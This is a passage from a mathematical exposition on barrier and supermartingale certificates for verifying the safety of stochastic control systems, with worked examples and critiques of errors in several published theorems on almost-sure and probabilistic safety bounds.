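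At r = 5/7 exactly, the system is still safe for every noise value, because |s| < 1 implies |s'| ≤ 0.5|s| + 0.5 < 1. But no certificate exists, because the noise value −5/7 holds the state 1 in place and the step condition fails there, just as it did at 2.5. The weaker step condition doesn't help a neural certificate, whose output varies continuously with the state. The system can come arbitrarily close to 1, so a continuous B that is at most 0 on every reachable state is also at most 0 at the unsafe state 1.

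When r is above 5/7, the probability of staying safe forever is 0. For example, when r = 0.8 and the next five errors all lie between −0.8 and −0.75, each step from a state s ≥ 0 gives s' ≥ 0.5s + 0.525. Even from s = 0, the state climbs to at least 0.525, 0.788, 0.919, 0.984 and 1.017. Each error falls in that range with probability 0.05/1.6 = 1/32. The same argument works for negative states with the signs reversed, so every safe state has a chance of at least 1/32⁵, about 3 × 10⁻⁸, of failing within five steps. The probability of surviving m blocks of five steps is therefore at most (1 − 1/32⁵)ᵐ, which tends to 0 as m grows. The same reasoning works for every r above 5/7, but as r approaches 5/7 the blocks get longer and the chance of failure in each block gets smaller.

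The safety probability falls to 0 because the chance of failure has the same positive lower bound in every safe state. If the chance of failure fell to 0 in some part of the safe region, some trajectories could settle there, and the safety probability could lie strictly between 0 and 1.

The jump from 1 to 0 has little bearing on how well the controller works in practice. With r = 0.714 the system is safe forever, and with r = 0.715 it eventually fails with probability one. But starting from 0, the system with r = 0.715 can't fail in fewer than ten steps, and failing at the tenth takes ten consecutive errors of almost exactly the sensor's maximum size. Over any realistic number of steps, the two systems have nearly the same probability of staying safe, so an engineer would regard the two sensors as equally good.

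### Noise without bounds

With Gaussian errors, the linear controller u = −0.7(s + δ) has no certificate. From every state, some error moves the system into the unsafe set, so B cannot stay at or below 0. But an error affects the system only through the controller's action, and many controllers limit their actions. A bounded activation function in a network's last layer limits the action however large the error is, and so does a motor with limited force.

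Suppose the plant is s' = 0.8s + u, which settles down without any control, and the motor cannot deliver more than 0.15 in either direction. Whatever the sensor reads, |s'| ≤ 0.8|s| + 0.15. The function B(s) = |s| − 0.75 with λ = 0.2 satisfies the step condition, because

0.8|s| + 0.15 − 0.75 = 0.8(|s| − 0.75).

The barrier function is negative on the initial states and positive on the unsafe ones, so the system is safe with probability one even under Gaussian observation noise.

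This proof would hold equally well if the motor pushed at random, so it is not evidence that the controller is good. When every reading is possible, the certificate has to cover every action the controller ever outputs, so the guarantee depends on the plant and the limit on the motor. In the running example, the state of the plant s' = 1.2s + u grows without control, and limiting the action to 0.5 does not keep it safe. Two sufficiently wrong readings push the state from 0 to 0.5 and then to 1.1. From any safe state, Gaussian errors produce such a pair with at least some fixed positive probability, so the system eventually fails with probability one.

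Gaussian process noise is worse because it acts on the state directly, without passing through the controller. If a Gaussian disturbance ω is added to the stable plant, giving s' = 0.8s + u + ω, a single disturbance can push the state past 1 from anywhere in the safe region. The probability of this at each step again has a positive lower bound, so the probability of staying safe forever is 0. Safety can be proved with probability one only in special cases, such as when the disturbance vanishes near the unsafe set or a mechanical stop holds the state back.

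A modelling convention can hide this problem. Oumer and colleagues, who allow unbounded noise and seek a probability of safety rather than certainty, make the standard assumption that the process stops when it would leave the state space S, and keep it at its last state inside. Suppose S = [−2, 2] and a gust would throw the state from 0.5 to 3. The modelled state then stays at 0.5 forever, and the exit is not counted as a failure. Treating every exit from S as an entry into the unsafe set avoids this error.

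### Why a condition on the average is not enough

It is tempting to replace "for every noise value" in the step condition by an average over the noise. Many more functions would qualify, but the theorem would be false. In the running example with r = 1, take B(s) = s² − 0.5 and λ = 0.75. B is negative on the initial states and positive on the unsafe ones, and the expected next value is

0.25s² + 0.49/3 − 0.5 ≈ 0.25s² − 0.337,

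which is below (1 − λ)B(s) = 0.25s² − 0.125 at every state. The averaged condition holds everywhere, yet this system eventually fails with probability one. Ville's inequality offers no rescue, because B takes negative values.

A theorem in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (Clark, 2020) contained this mistake for systems in continuous time, where the controller corrects the motion continuously while random noise disturbs it. A control barrier function resembles a barrier certificate, but it is used to choose the controller's actions rather than to check an existing controller. The safe region is where h(x) ≥ 0, so h corresponds to −B. For a "zero" control barrier function, the controller must be able to keep the expected rate of change of h at or above −h(x) wherever h is positive. Clark claimed that a system controlled this way stays safe for all time with probability one.

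*Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) retracted the claim; Clark is the same Clark as in the original paper. The counterexample has no controller. The state x is a Brownian motion, a continuous random path whose change over a time t is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance t, and h(x) = x. The expected rate of change of h is 0, which is at least −x whenever x is positive, so the condition holds. But a Brownian motion that starts at 1 drops below 0 by time 1 with probability 0.32, by time 100 with probability 0.92, and eventually with probability one.

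The original proof compared h with a simpler process over the intervals between successive crossings of a fixed level, and used induction to go from each interval to the next. The induction covers every interval, but the intervals may not cover all of time. Once a Brownian path touches a level, it crosses that level infinitely often in any period immediately afterwards, however short. All the crossing times in the proof then coincide, and the induction never gets past that moment. So and colleagues list five later papers that used the false guarantee.

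Clark's companion result survives. It concerns "reciprocal" functions, which grow to infinity as the state approaches the boundary of the safe region. The original proof used the same induction, and So and colleagues could neither repair it nor find a counterexample, so they proved the result by another method. From it they derived a corrected condition for h. Let m be the expected rate of change of h and v the strength of the noise acting on h. The condition is

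m ≥ v²/h − h²α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The new term v²/h grows without limit as h approaches 0, so if the noise does not fade at the boundary, the controller must push back with unlimited force. *Safety-Critical Control of Stochastic Systems using Stochastic Control Barrier Functions* (2021) also notes the need for unbounded control inputs there. No real motor can supply them.

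Unlimited force is not enough either. The force must also grow fast enough near the boundary. With v = 1, a push of 1/√h becomes infinite at the boundary, but the system still reaches it with positive probability, whereas with a push of 1/h it never does. *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems With Quantitative Evaluation of Probability* (Nishimura and Hoshino, 2022) gives sufficient conditions for safety with probability one and adds a separate kind of function that yields only a probability of staying in the safe set.

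The counterexample does not affect the theorem of Zhi and colleagues, because the theorem requires the step condition to hold for every noise value. But the counterexample matters for anyone who trains such a certificate on sampled noise. Averaging the samples at each state, as one does for a probability bound, would only test whether the condition holds on average.

### Checking several steps at once

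The one-step argument can fail even for a system that is safe for every noise value, because the step condition also applies to states that the system never visits. Oumer and colleagues point out that a property of all reachable states is often not inductive, meaning that one step can lead from a state that has the property to one that lacks it. A 2-inductive or, in general, k-inductive certificate uses several consecutive states instead of one. The idea comes from hardware and software verification.

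A four-state system shows the benefit. Place state a at −1, b at 1, x at 0 and u at 2 on a line. The system starts at a and alternates between a and b. State x leads to u, the only unsafe state, and u leads back to a. Nothing leads to x, so the system is safe. Suppose the search is limited to straight-line functions B(s) = ps + q. The value of B at 0 is the average of its values at −1 and 1, so if B is at most 0 at a and b, it is also at most 0 at x. But x leads to u, where B must be positive. Every function in the family therefore violates even the weaker step condition.

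The two-step version requires B ≤ 0 at the initial state and at the state after it. In addition, whenever B ≤ 0 at two consecutive states, B must be at most 0 at the next one. The function B(s) = s − 1.5 meets these requirements:

| Three consecutive states | Values of B | Does the two-step condition hold? |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, a | −2.5, −0.5, −2.5 | Yes, the third value is negative |
| b, a, b | −0.5, −2.5, −0.5 | Yes, the third value is negative |
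| x, u, a | −1.5, 0.5, −2.5 | Yes, B is positive at u, so nothing is required |
| u, a, b | 0.5, −2.5, −0.5 | Yes, B is positive at u, so nothing is required |

For general k, Zhi and colleagues require B ≤ 0 at the first k states from every initial state, for every noise sequence from the support. They also require that k consecutive states with B ≤ 0 are always followed by another state with B ≤ 0. By induction, B ≤ 0 at every later state too, so the system is safe.

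The required k depends on how long the system could stay among the misleading states. If a further unreachable state w with B(w) ≤ 0 led to x, the sequence w, x, u would violate the two-step condition, and k = 3 would be necessary. If some noise value kept the system at x, then x could repeat any number of times before u, and no k would work. The alternative to increasing k is to use a richer family of functions. In the four-state example, the cubic (s + 1)(s − 1)² is 0 at a and b, 1 at x and 3 at u, so it satisfies the weaker step condition with k = 1.

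An "if … then" condition is hard to build into a numerical search. Zhi and colleagues replace it by a linear inequality that implies it:

B(sₖ) ≤ τ₀B(s₀) + τ₁B(s₁) + … + τₖ₋₁B(sₖ₋₁),

with constants τᵢ ≥ 0, for every state s₀ in S and every sequence of k noise values from the support. If all the values on the right are at most 0, so is their weighted sum, and therefore so is B(sₖ). For k = 1 the inequality reads B(s₁) ≤ τ₀B(s₀), which is the original step condition with τ₀ = 1 − λ, except that τ₀ may now also be 1 or more. In the four-state example, τ₀ = 1 and τ₁ = 0 work, because B after two steps is never above its starting value.

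The linear inequality is stricter than the condition it replaces. If the system in the example instead stays at u once it gets there, the two-step condition still holds for B(s) = s − 1.5, but the sequence x, u, u now requires 0.5 ≤ −1.5τ₀ + 0.5τ₁, so τ₁ must be at least 1. The sequence b, a, b requires 0.5τ₀ + 2.5τ₁ ≤ 0.5, so τ₁ can be at most 0.2, and no constants satisfy both requirements.

Looking further ahead also makes the check larger, because each additional step adds new noise values. For a system with four state variables and noise on each, the one-step condition ranges over eight numbers and the two-step condition over twelve. Even so, Zhi and colleagues found 2-inductive certificates for two systems for which their search for an ordinary certificate had failed.

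### When the search finds no certificate

A system may be safe even if the search finds no certificate, so UniQQ reports "Unknown" when its time runs out. The running example at r = 5/7 is safe for every noise value but has no certificate. The step condition also fails for any system that is safe with probability one but not for every noise value. Often a certificate exists, but it lies outside the family of functions searched or training misses it.

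The usual response is to enlarge the family, for example by raising the degree of a polynomial or changing the architecture of a neural network. Oumer and colleagues warn that this makes the search require more computation and may still be inconclusive. They cite a case in which computing certificates took about two minutes, but the SMT solver had not finished verifying them when it reached its six-hour limit.

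One finite sequence of noise values from the support that drives the state into the interior of the unsafe set is enough to prove that a system is not almost surely safe, provided that f and π are continuous. In the running example with r = 0.8, the three errors of −0.8 from a start at 0.2 are such a sequence. Random simulation would almost never find a failure this rare, but an optimiser that searches for the worst errors would find it at once. A proven upper bound below 1 on the safety probability also shows that the system is not almost surely safe.

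*Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (Mallik and Žikelić, 2026) studies random systems with unknown parameters, such as a failure rate. It divides the possible parameter values into a region where one certificate proves that a requirement holds and a region where another proves that it fails. In an approximate version of the problem, the user specifies what fraction of the parameter values may remain undecided.

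## Bounding the safety probability over unlimited time

When the proof of almost-sure safety fails, UniQQ instead bounds the safety probability over unlimited time. The certificates for these bounds constrain B only on average over the noise, so B must also stay within fixed limits.

In a chain with three states, the bounds are easy to compare with the exact safety probability. From the start state a, the system moves to the unsafe state u with probability 0.1, moves to a harbour state h with probability 0.3, and stays at a with probability 0.6. It never leaves u or h. The system eventually leaves a, and when it does, it goes to u with probability 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, so the safety probability is 0.75.

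### The lower bound

For a lower bound, Zhi and colleagues look for a function B such that

- B(s) ≥ 0 for every state s in S,
- B(s) ≥ 1 for every unsafe state s,
- E[B(s') | s] ≤ B(s) for every state s outside the unsafe set.

The safety probability from an initial state s₀ is then at least 1 − B(s₀). The values of B along a run, stopped when the run first enters the unsafe set, form a non-negative supermartingale that starts at B(s₀). By Ville's inequality, these values reach 1 with probability at most B(s₀), and they reach 1 on every run that enters the unsafe set.

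On the chain, take B(u) = 1 and B(h) = 0. The averaged condition at a is

0.1 · 1 + 0.3 · 0 + 0.6B(a) ≤ B(a),

which means B(a) ≥ 0.25. Choosing B(a) = 0.25 gives a lower bound of 0.75, which is exact. A worse choice of B is still valid but proves less. With B(h) = 0.2, for example, B(a) has to be at least 0.4, and the bound drops to 0.6.

The choice of B matters even more in a continuous system. Suppose the sensor in the running example has an error proportional to the state, so it reports s(1 + δ) with δ uniform on [−1, 1]. The next state is

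s' = 1.2s − 0.7s(1 + δ) = (0.5 − 0.7δ)s,

so each step multiplies the state by a random factor between −0.2 and 1.2. The function B(s) = |s|ᵖ is a certificate if the factor's absolute value, raised to the power p, is at most 1 on average. This holds for every whole number p from 1 to 16 and fails for p = 17.

| p | Average of the factor's absolute value to the power p | Lower bound from 0.2 | Lower bound from 0.9 |
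|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.96 | 0.19 |
| 8 | 0.41 | 0.999997 | 0.57 |
| 16 | 0.93 | 1 − 7 × 10⁻¹² | 0.81 |

From 0.9, the next step fails if the factor is at least 10/9, which happens with probability 0.063. The true safety probability from 0.9 is therefore between 0.81 and 0.94. A reviewer who saw only the certificate with p = 1 would know only that this probability is at least 0.1, a bound far too low to justify approving the controller.

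Mallik and Žikelić state the same kind of certificate for a required probability p chosen in advance. Their function V is at most 1 on the initial states and at least 1/(1 − p) on the unsafe states, so B = (1 − p)V has the form above. V must not rise on average, but only at states where V ≤ 1/(1 − p), which are those where B ≤ 1. This weaker requirement is enough, because capping B at 1 gives a function that meets the condition at every safe state. The fraction 1/(1 − p) is undefined for p = 1, and for that case they recommend proving safety for every noise value.

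The averaged condition is easy to get wrong. In Mallik and Žikelić's safety example, the state starts between 2 and 3 and changes at each step by a + u₁ + ω, where a is an action between 0 and 0.6, u₁ is an unknown constant between −0.25 and −0.125, and ω is uniform on [−0.75, 0.25]. The state stops changing once it leaves [0, 100]. They claim that it stays at or below 90 forever with probability at least 0.1, whatever actions the controller chooses, and their certificate is V = 0.011s − u₁ − 0.00002. But if the controller always chooses 0.6 and u₁ is −0.125, the state rises by 0.6 − 0.125 − 0.25 = 0.225 per step on average. V then rises on average too, which violates the condition. The claim is also false as printed, because with these values nearly every run drifts past 90. The same V would be a valid certificate if the actions could not exceed 0.375.

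### Why a positive bound needs somewhere safe to settle

In the running example with r = 1, the best possible lower bound over unlimited time is 0, because the system eventually fails with probability one. With the proportional sensor error, the bound for a system starting at 0.2 is almost 1. A proportional error shrinks as the state approaches 0, so the state can settle there, while a constant error keeps pushing it away.

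Some such place is necessary in every system with a positive safety probability. Let P(s) be the safety probability from s over unlimited time, and let m be the smallest number that no P(s) exceeds. To stay safe forever from s, the system has to stay safe for n steps and then stay safe forever from the state it has reached. Hence

P(s) ≤ m · (probability of staying safe for n steps from s).

As n grows, the probability in brackets approaches P(s), which gives P(s) ≤ m · P(s). If P(s) is positive for even one state, m must be 1. So either every state has safety probability 0, or some states have safety probabilities arbitrarily close to 1.

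An engineer can use this to decide when to look for a positive lower bound on the probability of safety over unlimited time. A vehicle that parks at the end of its trip may have one, because it is safe once parked. A drone that must hover forever in gusts of unbounded strength has none, so its safety probability can only have a positive lower bound over a fixed number of steps.

### The upper bound

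An upper bound on the safety probability is a lower bound on the probability of failure, so its certificate has to rise on average. It consists of a function B and a constant γ, with 0 < γ < 1, such that

- 0 ≤ B(s) ≤ 1 for every state s in S,
- B(s) ≤ γE[B(s') | s] for every state s outside the unsafe set.

The safety probability from s₀ is then at most 1 − B(s₀). Roughly, a positive value of B must keep growing on average while the system stays safe. Since B can't exceed 1, this growth has to end, so some runs must fail.

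Zhi and colleagues prove the bound with the optional stopping theorem. For a submartingale, this theorem implies that stopping by a fixed time cannot lower the expected value. Let κ be the step at which the system first enters the unsafe set, with κ = ∞ if it never does. By the second condition, the values γᵗB(sₜ) form a submartingale up to step κ. Stop at κ or at step n, whichever comes first. The expected value at the stop is at least the starting value B(s₀). Runs that fail by step n contribute at most their probability, because γᵗB(sₜ) never exceeds 1. Each of the other runs has a value of at most γⁿ. Therefore

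B(s₀) ≤ (probability of failing by step n) + γⁿ.

As n grows, γⁿ tends to 0, so the probability of ever failing is at least B(s₀).

On the chain, the second condition at h is B(h) ≤ γB(h), which forces B(h) = 0. With B(u) = 1, the condition at a is B(a) ≤ γ(0.1 + 0.6B(a)), and the largest value it permits is

B(a) = 0.1γ/(1 − 0.6γ).

The upper bound is 0.804 for γ = 0.9, 0.756 for γ = 0.99, and 0.751 for γ = 0.999. Combining the lower bound with the certificate for γ = 0.99 shows that the safety probability is between 0.75 and 0.756.

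The theorem would be false with γ = 1. The function that equals 1 everywhere would then satisfy both conditions for every system and give an upper bound of 0, which would imply that every system eventually fails. The proof breaks down at the term γⁿ, which would stay at 1. On the chain, the runs that end up in h would keep the value 1 forever, although they never fail.

The factor γ acts as if someone safely switched the system off with probability 1 − γ before every step. The largest B that satisfies the conditions is the probability that the system fails before it is switched off. With γ = 0.99 the system runs for about 100 steps on average, so the certificate can detect only failures that tend to happen within a few hundred steps. For example, a system that fails with probability one in a million at each step, and otherwise stays where it is, has a true safety probability of 0, but the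 best upper bound with γ = 0.99 is 0.9999. Lowering the bound to 0.01 requires γ = 1 − 10⁻⁸. An upper bound near 1 is therefore weak evidence of safety, since it may only mean that γ is too small for how slowly the system fails.

### A contradiction in the published conditions

In both the conference paper and the technical report, Zhi and colleagues' theorem also requires constants ε and ε', with 0 ≤ ε' < ε ≤ 1, such that B is at least ε on the initial states and at most ε' on the unsafe states. No function can satisfy this requirement together with the others, and neither version mentions the problem.

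To see why, let M be the smallest number that B never exceeds. Outside the unsafe set, B(s) ≤ γE[B(s') | s] ≤ γM, because the next state also lies in S. On the unsafe set, B is at most ε'. Hence M is at most the larger of γM and ε'. But M ≥ ε > 0, so γM < M. Therefore M ≤ ε', which contradicts M ≥ ε > ε'.

The extra requirement is also backwards, since B(s) stands for a chance of failure and should be highest on the unsafe states. Deleting the requirement repairs the theorem, because the proof never uses it.

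The mistake also appears in the training method. In the technical report, Zhi and colleagues train the network for this certificate to minimise a loss function that penalises values above ε' on the unsafe states. The conference paper nevertheless reports upper bounds from trained and validated networks. Those networks cannot have satisfied the printed conditions, so the validation either tested something else or missed a violation. The reported bounds may still be correct, but the printed theorem cannot justify them.

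### Looking several steps ahead

A function that is close to being a certificate may rise on average over one step and fall back over the next. A k-inductive certificate allows this. For the lower bound, Zhi and colleagues keep the requirements that B is non-negative and at least 1 on the unsafe states, and replace the averaged condition by two weaker ones, which must hold at every state in S:

- the expected value of B after one step is at most B(s) + c, for a constant c ≥ 0,
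- the expected value of B after k steps is at most B(s).

The safety probability is then at least

1 − kB(s₀) − k(k − 1)c/2.

For instance, if B alternates between 0.1 and 0.15 along every run, it meets these conditions with k = 2 and c = 0.05, although it is not an ordinary certificate. If B starts at 0.1, the bound is 1 − 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.75.

This formula also follows from the ordinary theorem. Let V(s) be the sum of B(s) and the expected values of B after 1, 2, …, k − 1 steps. Moving one step ahead removes B(s) from the sum and adds the expected value after k steps, which is no larger, so V doesn't rise on average. V is also at least as large as B, so it is at least 1 on the unsafe states. V is therefore an ordinary certificate, and its starting value is at most

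B(s₀) + (B(s₀) + c) + … + (B(s₀) + (k − 1)c) = kB(s₀) + k(k − 1)c/2.

Any bound proved by looking k steps ahead can thus also be proved with an ordinary certificate. Looking ahead may still make a certificate easier to find, because B can be much simpler than V, but the factor k weakens the bound. On the chain, where an ordinary certificate gives exactly 0.75, the formula with k = 2 gives at most 0.5.

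For the upper bound, Zhi and colleagues use the same formula with c ≤ 0, and this time the factor k is a mistake. Their conditions are that B lies between 0 and 1, that its expected value after one step is at least B(s) + c, and that B(s) is at most γᵏ times its expected value after k steps wherever s is safe. They also repeat the contradictory requirement about ε and ε'. As printed, then, no function satisfies the theorem's conditions, and it is true only in the empty sense that it never applies. Without the contradictory requirement, the chain is a counterexample. Take γ = 0.99, c = 0, B(u) = 1 and B(h) = 0, and give B(a) the largest value that the k-step condition permits:

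| k | B(a) | Claimed upper bound | True safety probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.244 | 0.756 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.242 | 0.515 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.241 | 0.278 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.239 | 0.045 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.237 | −0.184 | 0.75 |

The claimed bound is below the true probability from k = 2 onwards, and it is negative for k = 5. Zhi and colleagues advise choosing k small enough that the formula doesn't fall below zero, but the bounds for k = 2, 3 and 4 are false even though they aren't negative.

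The proof in the technical report by Zhi and colleagues splits the stopped sequence into k subsequences, each containing every k-th value. It then equates the expected final value of the whole sequence with the sum of the subsequences' expected final values. But once the system has stopped, every subsequence has the same value as the whole sequence, so the sum is k times too large.

A sum of k values works for the lower bound because a certificate there may exceed 1. A certificate for the upper bound must not exceed 1, so the proof would need an average instead, which removes the factor k.

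In the corrected result, the safety probability is at most 1 − B(s₀) for every k. The proof applies the argument for the ordinary upper bound to every k-th state, with γᵏ in place of γ, and stops at the first of these states that comes at or after the first failure. The condition with the constant c is then unnecessary. On the chain with k = 2, the corrected bound is 0.758.

### How good the best certificate can be

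When a search finds only a weak lower bound on the probability of safety, the true probability may be that low, or the search may have missed a better certificate. *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks* (Abate, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) proves that an exact certificate always exists in principle. The paper studies the probability that a random system ever reaches a given target set, which is the probability of failure when the target is the unsafe set.

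Write Fₜ(s) for the probability of failing within t steps from s, and suppose B satisfies the three conditions for a lower bound. F₀ is 1 on the unsafe states and 0 elsewhere, so it never exceeds B. If Fₜ never exceeds B, then for every safe state s

Fₜ₊₁(s) = E[Fₜ(s') | s] ≤ E[B(s') | s] ≤ B(s).

By induction, B is at least Fₜ for every t, so it is also at least F, the probability of ever failing. This is a second proof of the lower bound, and it doesn't use supermartingales.

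F also satisfies the three conditions, because it is non-negative, it equals 1 on the unsafe states, and from a safe state the chance of failing equals the average chance of failing from the next state. So F is the smallest certificate, and the bound it gives is exact from every initial state. Abate and colleagues phrase this in terms of fixed points and adapt the argument from earlier work by Takisaka and co-authors, which also covered systems with choices that have no assigned probabilities. The result requires neither continuous dynamics nor bounded noise.

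The equations that F satisfies usually have other solutions too. On the chain, B(h) can be any number x between 0 and 1, and the equation at a then gives B(a) = 0.25 + 0.75x. The true failure probability is the smallest solution, with x = 0. The other solutions overstate the risk, so they give valid lower bounds on safety but not valid upper bounds. With x = 1, for example, B is 1 everywhere. The constant γ rules out these other solutions by forcing x to be 0.

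This protection makes the upper bound somewhat less precise. Whenever failure is possible from a safe start, even the best certificate leaves a gap between the bound and the true safety probability, because γ discounts every failure that takes at least one step. The gap is at most (1 − γ) times the expected value of κ, where runs that never fail count as zero. On the chain with γ = 0.99, this limit is 0.01 · 0.625 = 0.00625, and the actual gap is 0.0062. In every system, the gap shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1, so the upper bound can be made as tight as desired.

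In practice, the search covers only one family of functions, which may not contain F or anything close to it. Abate and colleagues illustrate this with a small program whose true failure probability is piecewise constant. A straight line fits such a function badly. It would also become negative somewhere, so the linear method works only on a restricted range of states. Their networks add up the outputs of ReLU neurons, which are never negative, so they need no such restriction. These networks are continuous and can't reproduce the jumps exactly, but one with 12 neurons follows the true probability more closely than one with 3.

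## Bounding the safety probability over a fixed number of steps

At r = 0.8, the running example eventually fails with probability one, but when it starts at 0.2, it almost never fails within three steps. A certificate for a fixed number of steps can be used to prove the three-step result, because its value may rise slightly on average at every step, provided the total rise over T steps stays small.

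The bounds in this section are easy to check on a machine that breaks with probability 0.1 at each step. The machine is safe while it works and stays broken once it breaks, so its probability of staying safe for T steps is exactly 0.9ᵀ.

### Letting the certificate rise

Suppose B is never negative, is at least 1 on the unsafe states, and satisfies

E[B(s') | s] ≤ B(s) + c for every safe state s,

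with a constant c ≥ 0. Then the safety probability over T steps is at least

1 − B(s₀) − cT.

To prove this, we freeze the value of B when the system first fails. The expected value starts at B(s₀) and rises by at most c per step, so after T steps it is at most B(s₀) + cT. The frozen value is at least 1 on every run that has failed and at least 0 on the others, so its expected value is at least the probability of failure within T steps. That probability is therefore at most B(s₀) + cT.

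For the machine, let B = 0 while it works and B = 1 once it is broken. Then c = 0.1 and the bound is 1 − 0.1T. At T = 5 the bound is 0.5, while the true safety probability is 0.59. From T = 10 onward the bound is zero or negative, so it provides no information.

Steinhardt and Tedrake's *Finite-Time Regional Verification of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* uses a variant of the supermartingale result to bound the probability that a system leaves a region within a finite time. A process whose expected value may rise by at most c per step is now called a c-martingale. Zhi and colleagues state the linear bound correctly, but the proof in their technical report uses a process that contains (κ − t)c, where κ is the step of the first failure. At step t, κ is unknown and may be infinite. Replacing κ with the fixed horizon T repairs the proof.

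### How much the choice of B matters

Take the running example with r = 0.8, s₀ = 0.2 and T = 5. For B(s) = s², the expected next value is 0.25s² + 0.1045, so the expected rise is 0.1045 − 0.75s². This is largest at s = 0, which gives c = 0.1045. The bound is

1 − 0.04 − 5 · 0.1045 = 0.437.

For B(s) = s⁴, the expected next value is 0.0625s⁴ + 0.1568s² + 0.0197. The expected rise is largest at s² = 0.0836, where it equals 0.0262. The bound is now

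1 − 0.0016 − 5 · 0.0262 = 0.867.

Both functions describe the same controller and the same noise. The difference comes from how they treat states that are far from danger. One step from 0 can't take the state beyond 0.56, but s² assigns that state a value of 0.31, nearly a third of the value at which a failure counts. The fourth power assigns it 0.098 and the sixteenth power only 0.00009. Higher powers therefore rise less near the centre, up to a point:

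| B | c | Lower bound for T = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| s² | 0.1045 | 0.437 |
| s⁴ | 0.0262 | 0.867 |
| s⁸ | 0.0113 | 0.943 |
| s¹⁶ | 0.0075 | 0.962 |
| s²⁴ | 0.0083 | 0.958 |

Even the best of these bounds is far from the true safety probability. The corner volumes can be computed for steps 4 and 5 as they were for step 3, and together they give a failure probability of at most 0.000075, so the safety probability is above 0.9999. But a reviewer who requires 0.99 could not approve the controller with any certificate in the table.

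Part of the gap arises because B is continuous. At s = 0.99 the system fails at the next step with a probability of only about 0.05, but B must already be close to 1 at that point because it is at least 1 on the unsafe set. A good certificate has to stay low over most of the safe region and rise steeply just before the edge, which low-degree polynomials cannot do. Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti (2023), in *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions*, attribute loose bounds to searches over small classes of functions. They use neural networks as certificates instead and report bounds that are often tighter than those of earlier methods.

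A poor certificate can also lead to a controller that applies more control than necessary. Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan (2019), in *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control*, looked for the weakest linear controller with a proven failure probability of at most 0.30 over one second, for a continuous-time system with the same initial and unsafe sets as the running example. Higher-degree polynomial certificates allowed weaker controllers because they gave tighter bounds on each controller's failure probability. The improvement stopped between degrees 12 and 14.

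### Charging only the runs that survive

The linear bound subtracts c at every step, even though runs that have already failed cannot fail again. A certificate that tends to fall when it is high avoids some of this waste. Suppose B is again non-negative and at least 1 on the unsafe states, and that

E[B(s') | s] ≤ B(s)/α + β for every safe state s,

with α > 1 and 0 ≤ β < 1. For B(s) = s² in the running example with r = 0.8, this holds with α = 4 and β = 0.1045.

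If the inequality held at every step, the expected value of B would approach the level

L = αβ/(α − 1),

because a value of L reproduces itself: L/α + β = L. Starting from B(s₀), the expected value after T steps would be at most L − (L − B(s₀))α⁻ᵀ. This suggests the exponential formula for the safety probability,

1 − L + (L − B(s₀))α⁻ᵀ.

But the proof has to stop the process at the first failure, and the inequality may not hold for the stopped process. If B is capped at 1, the stopped value remains 1 after failure, so the inequality becomes 1 ≤ 1/α + β, which for α > 1 is equivalent to L ≥ 1. If L ≥ 1, the inequality holds both before and after failure, and the exponential formula is a valid lower bound.

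If L < 1, we can lower α until L reaches 1. This is allowed because a smaller α makes B(s)/α larger and the condition easier to meet. L reaches 1 when α = 1/(1 − β), and the exponential formula then becomes

(1 − B(s₀))(1 − β)ᵀ.

In this geometric bound, each step reduces the remaining probability of safety by at most a fraction β. For the machine, setting B = 0 in the working state and β = 0.1 gives exactly 0.9ᵀ.

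In the running example with r = 0.8 and B(s) = s², L is 0.139, so the geometric bound applies. For T = 5 it is

0.96 · 0.8955⁵ = 0.553,

compared with 0.437 from the linear bound. With s⁴ the improvement is smaller, from 0.867 to 0.873. The geometric bound matters more over longer horizons. With s², the linear bound is useless from T = 10, where the geometric bound is still 0.318. With s⁴, the linear bound is useless from T = 39, while the geometric bound at T = 50 is 0.26.

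The exponential formula improves on the linear bound when B falls slowly. Suppose the expected next value is at most 0.99B(s) + 0.02, which gives L = 2, and let B(s₀) = 0.04. Over 20 steps, the exponential formula gives a safety probability of at least 0.603, while the linear bound gives 0.56.

### Kushner's cases

Santoyo and colleagues state all three bounds in one theorem:

- the geometric bound if α > 1 and L ≤ 1,
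- the exponential formula if α > 1 and L > 1,
- the linear bound if α = 1, with β in the role of c.

They describe the theorem as an immediate corollary of a result in Harold Kushner's 1967 book *Stochastic Stability and Control*. With c = β, the geometric and exponential bounds are never worse than the linear one.

*Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions* (Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues, 2022) uses the condition with α and β but then sets α = 1 "without loss of generality" and states only the linear bound. That bound is valid for every α ≥ 1, since B(s)/α ≤ B(s), but setting α = 1 loses precision. In the running example with B(s) = s², the loss is the difference between 0.553 and 0.437.

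Santoyo and colleagues find B using sum-of-squares optimisation. A polynomial that is a sum of squares of other polynomials cannot be negative, and standard software can search for such polynomials. The search is tractable only for a fixed α, so they repeat it over a grid of values. Each search minimises γ + β, where γ is an upper limit on B over the initial states. They call this objective a heuristic that may not be the best. It gives β too little weight over a long horizon, because the linear bound multiplies β by T. Minimising γ + Tβ would fit that bound better without making the search harder.

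Their discrete-time test is a population model with two variables and Gaussian noise, over a horizon of two steps. With a certificate of degree 8, they compared the proven bound on the failure probability with a simulation:

| Noise level | Proven upper bound on failure | Failure frequency in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.069 | 0.006 |
| 0.2 | 0.342 | 0.051 |
| 0.3 | 0.574 | 0.118 |

After only two steps, the bounds are 5 to 12 times the simulated frequencies. If the safety probability must be at least 0.9, the certificate is enough to approve the system at the lowest noise level but not at a noise level of 0.2, even though the simulation suggests that the system meets the requirement there.

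### The exponential formula without its side condition

Zhi and colleagues also give the exponential formula as a theorem, but they don't require L ≥ 1 and they allow any α > 0 and any real β. The formula divides by zero at α = 1, and it can be false for L < 1.

The machine is a counterexample. With B = 0 in the working state, B = 1 in the broken state, α = 2 and β = 0.1, every printed condition holds and L is 0.2. The formula promises a safety probability of at least

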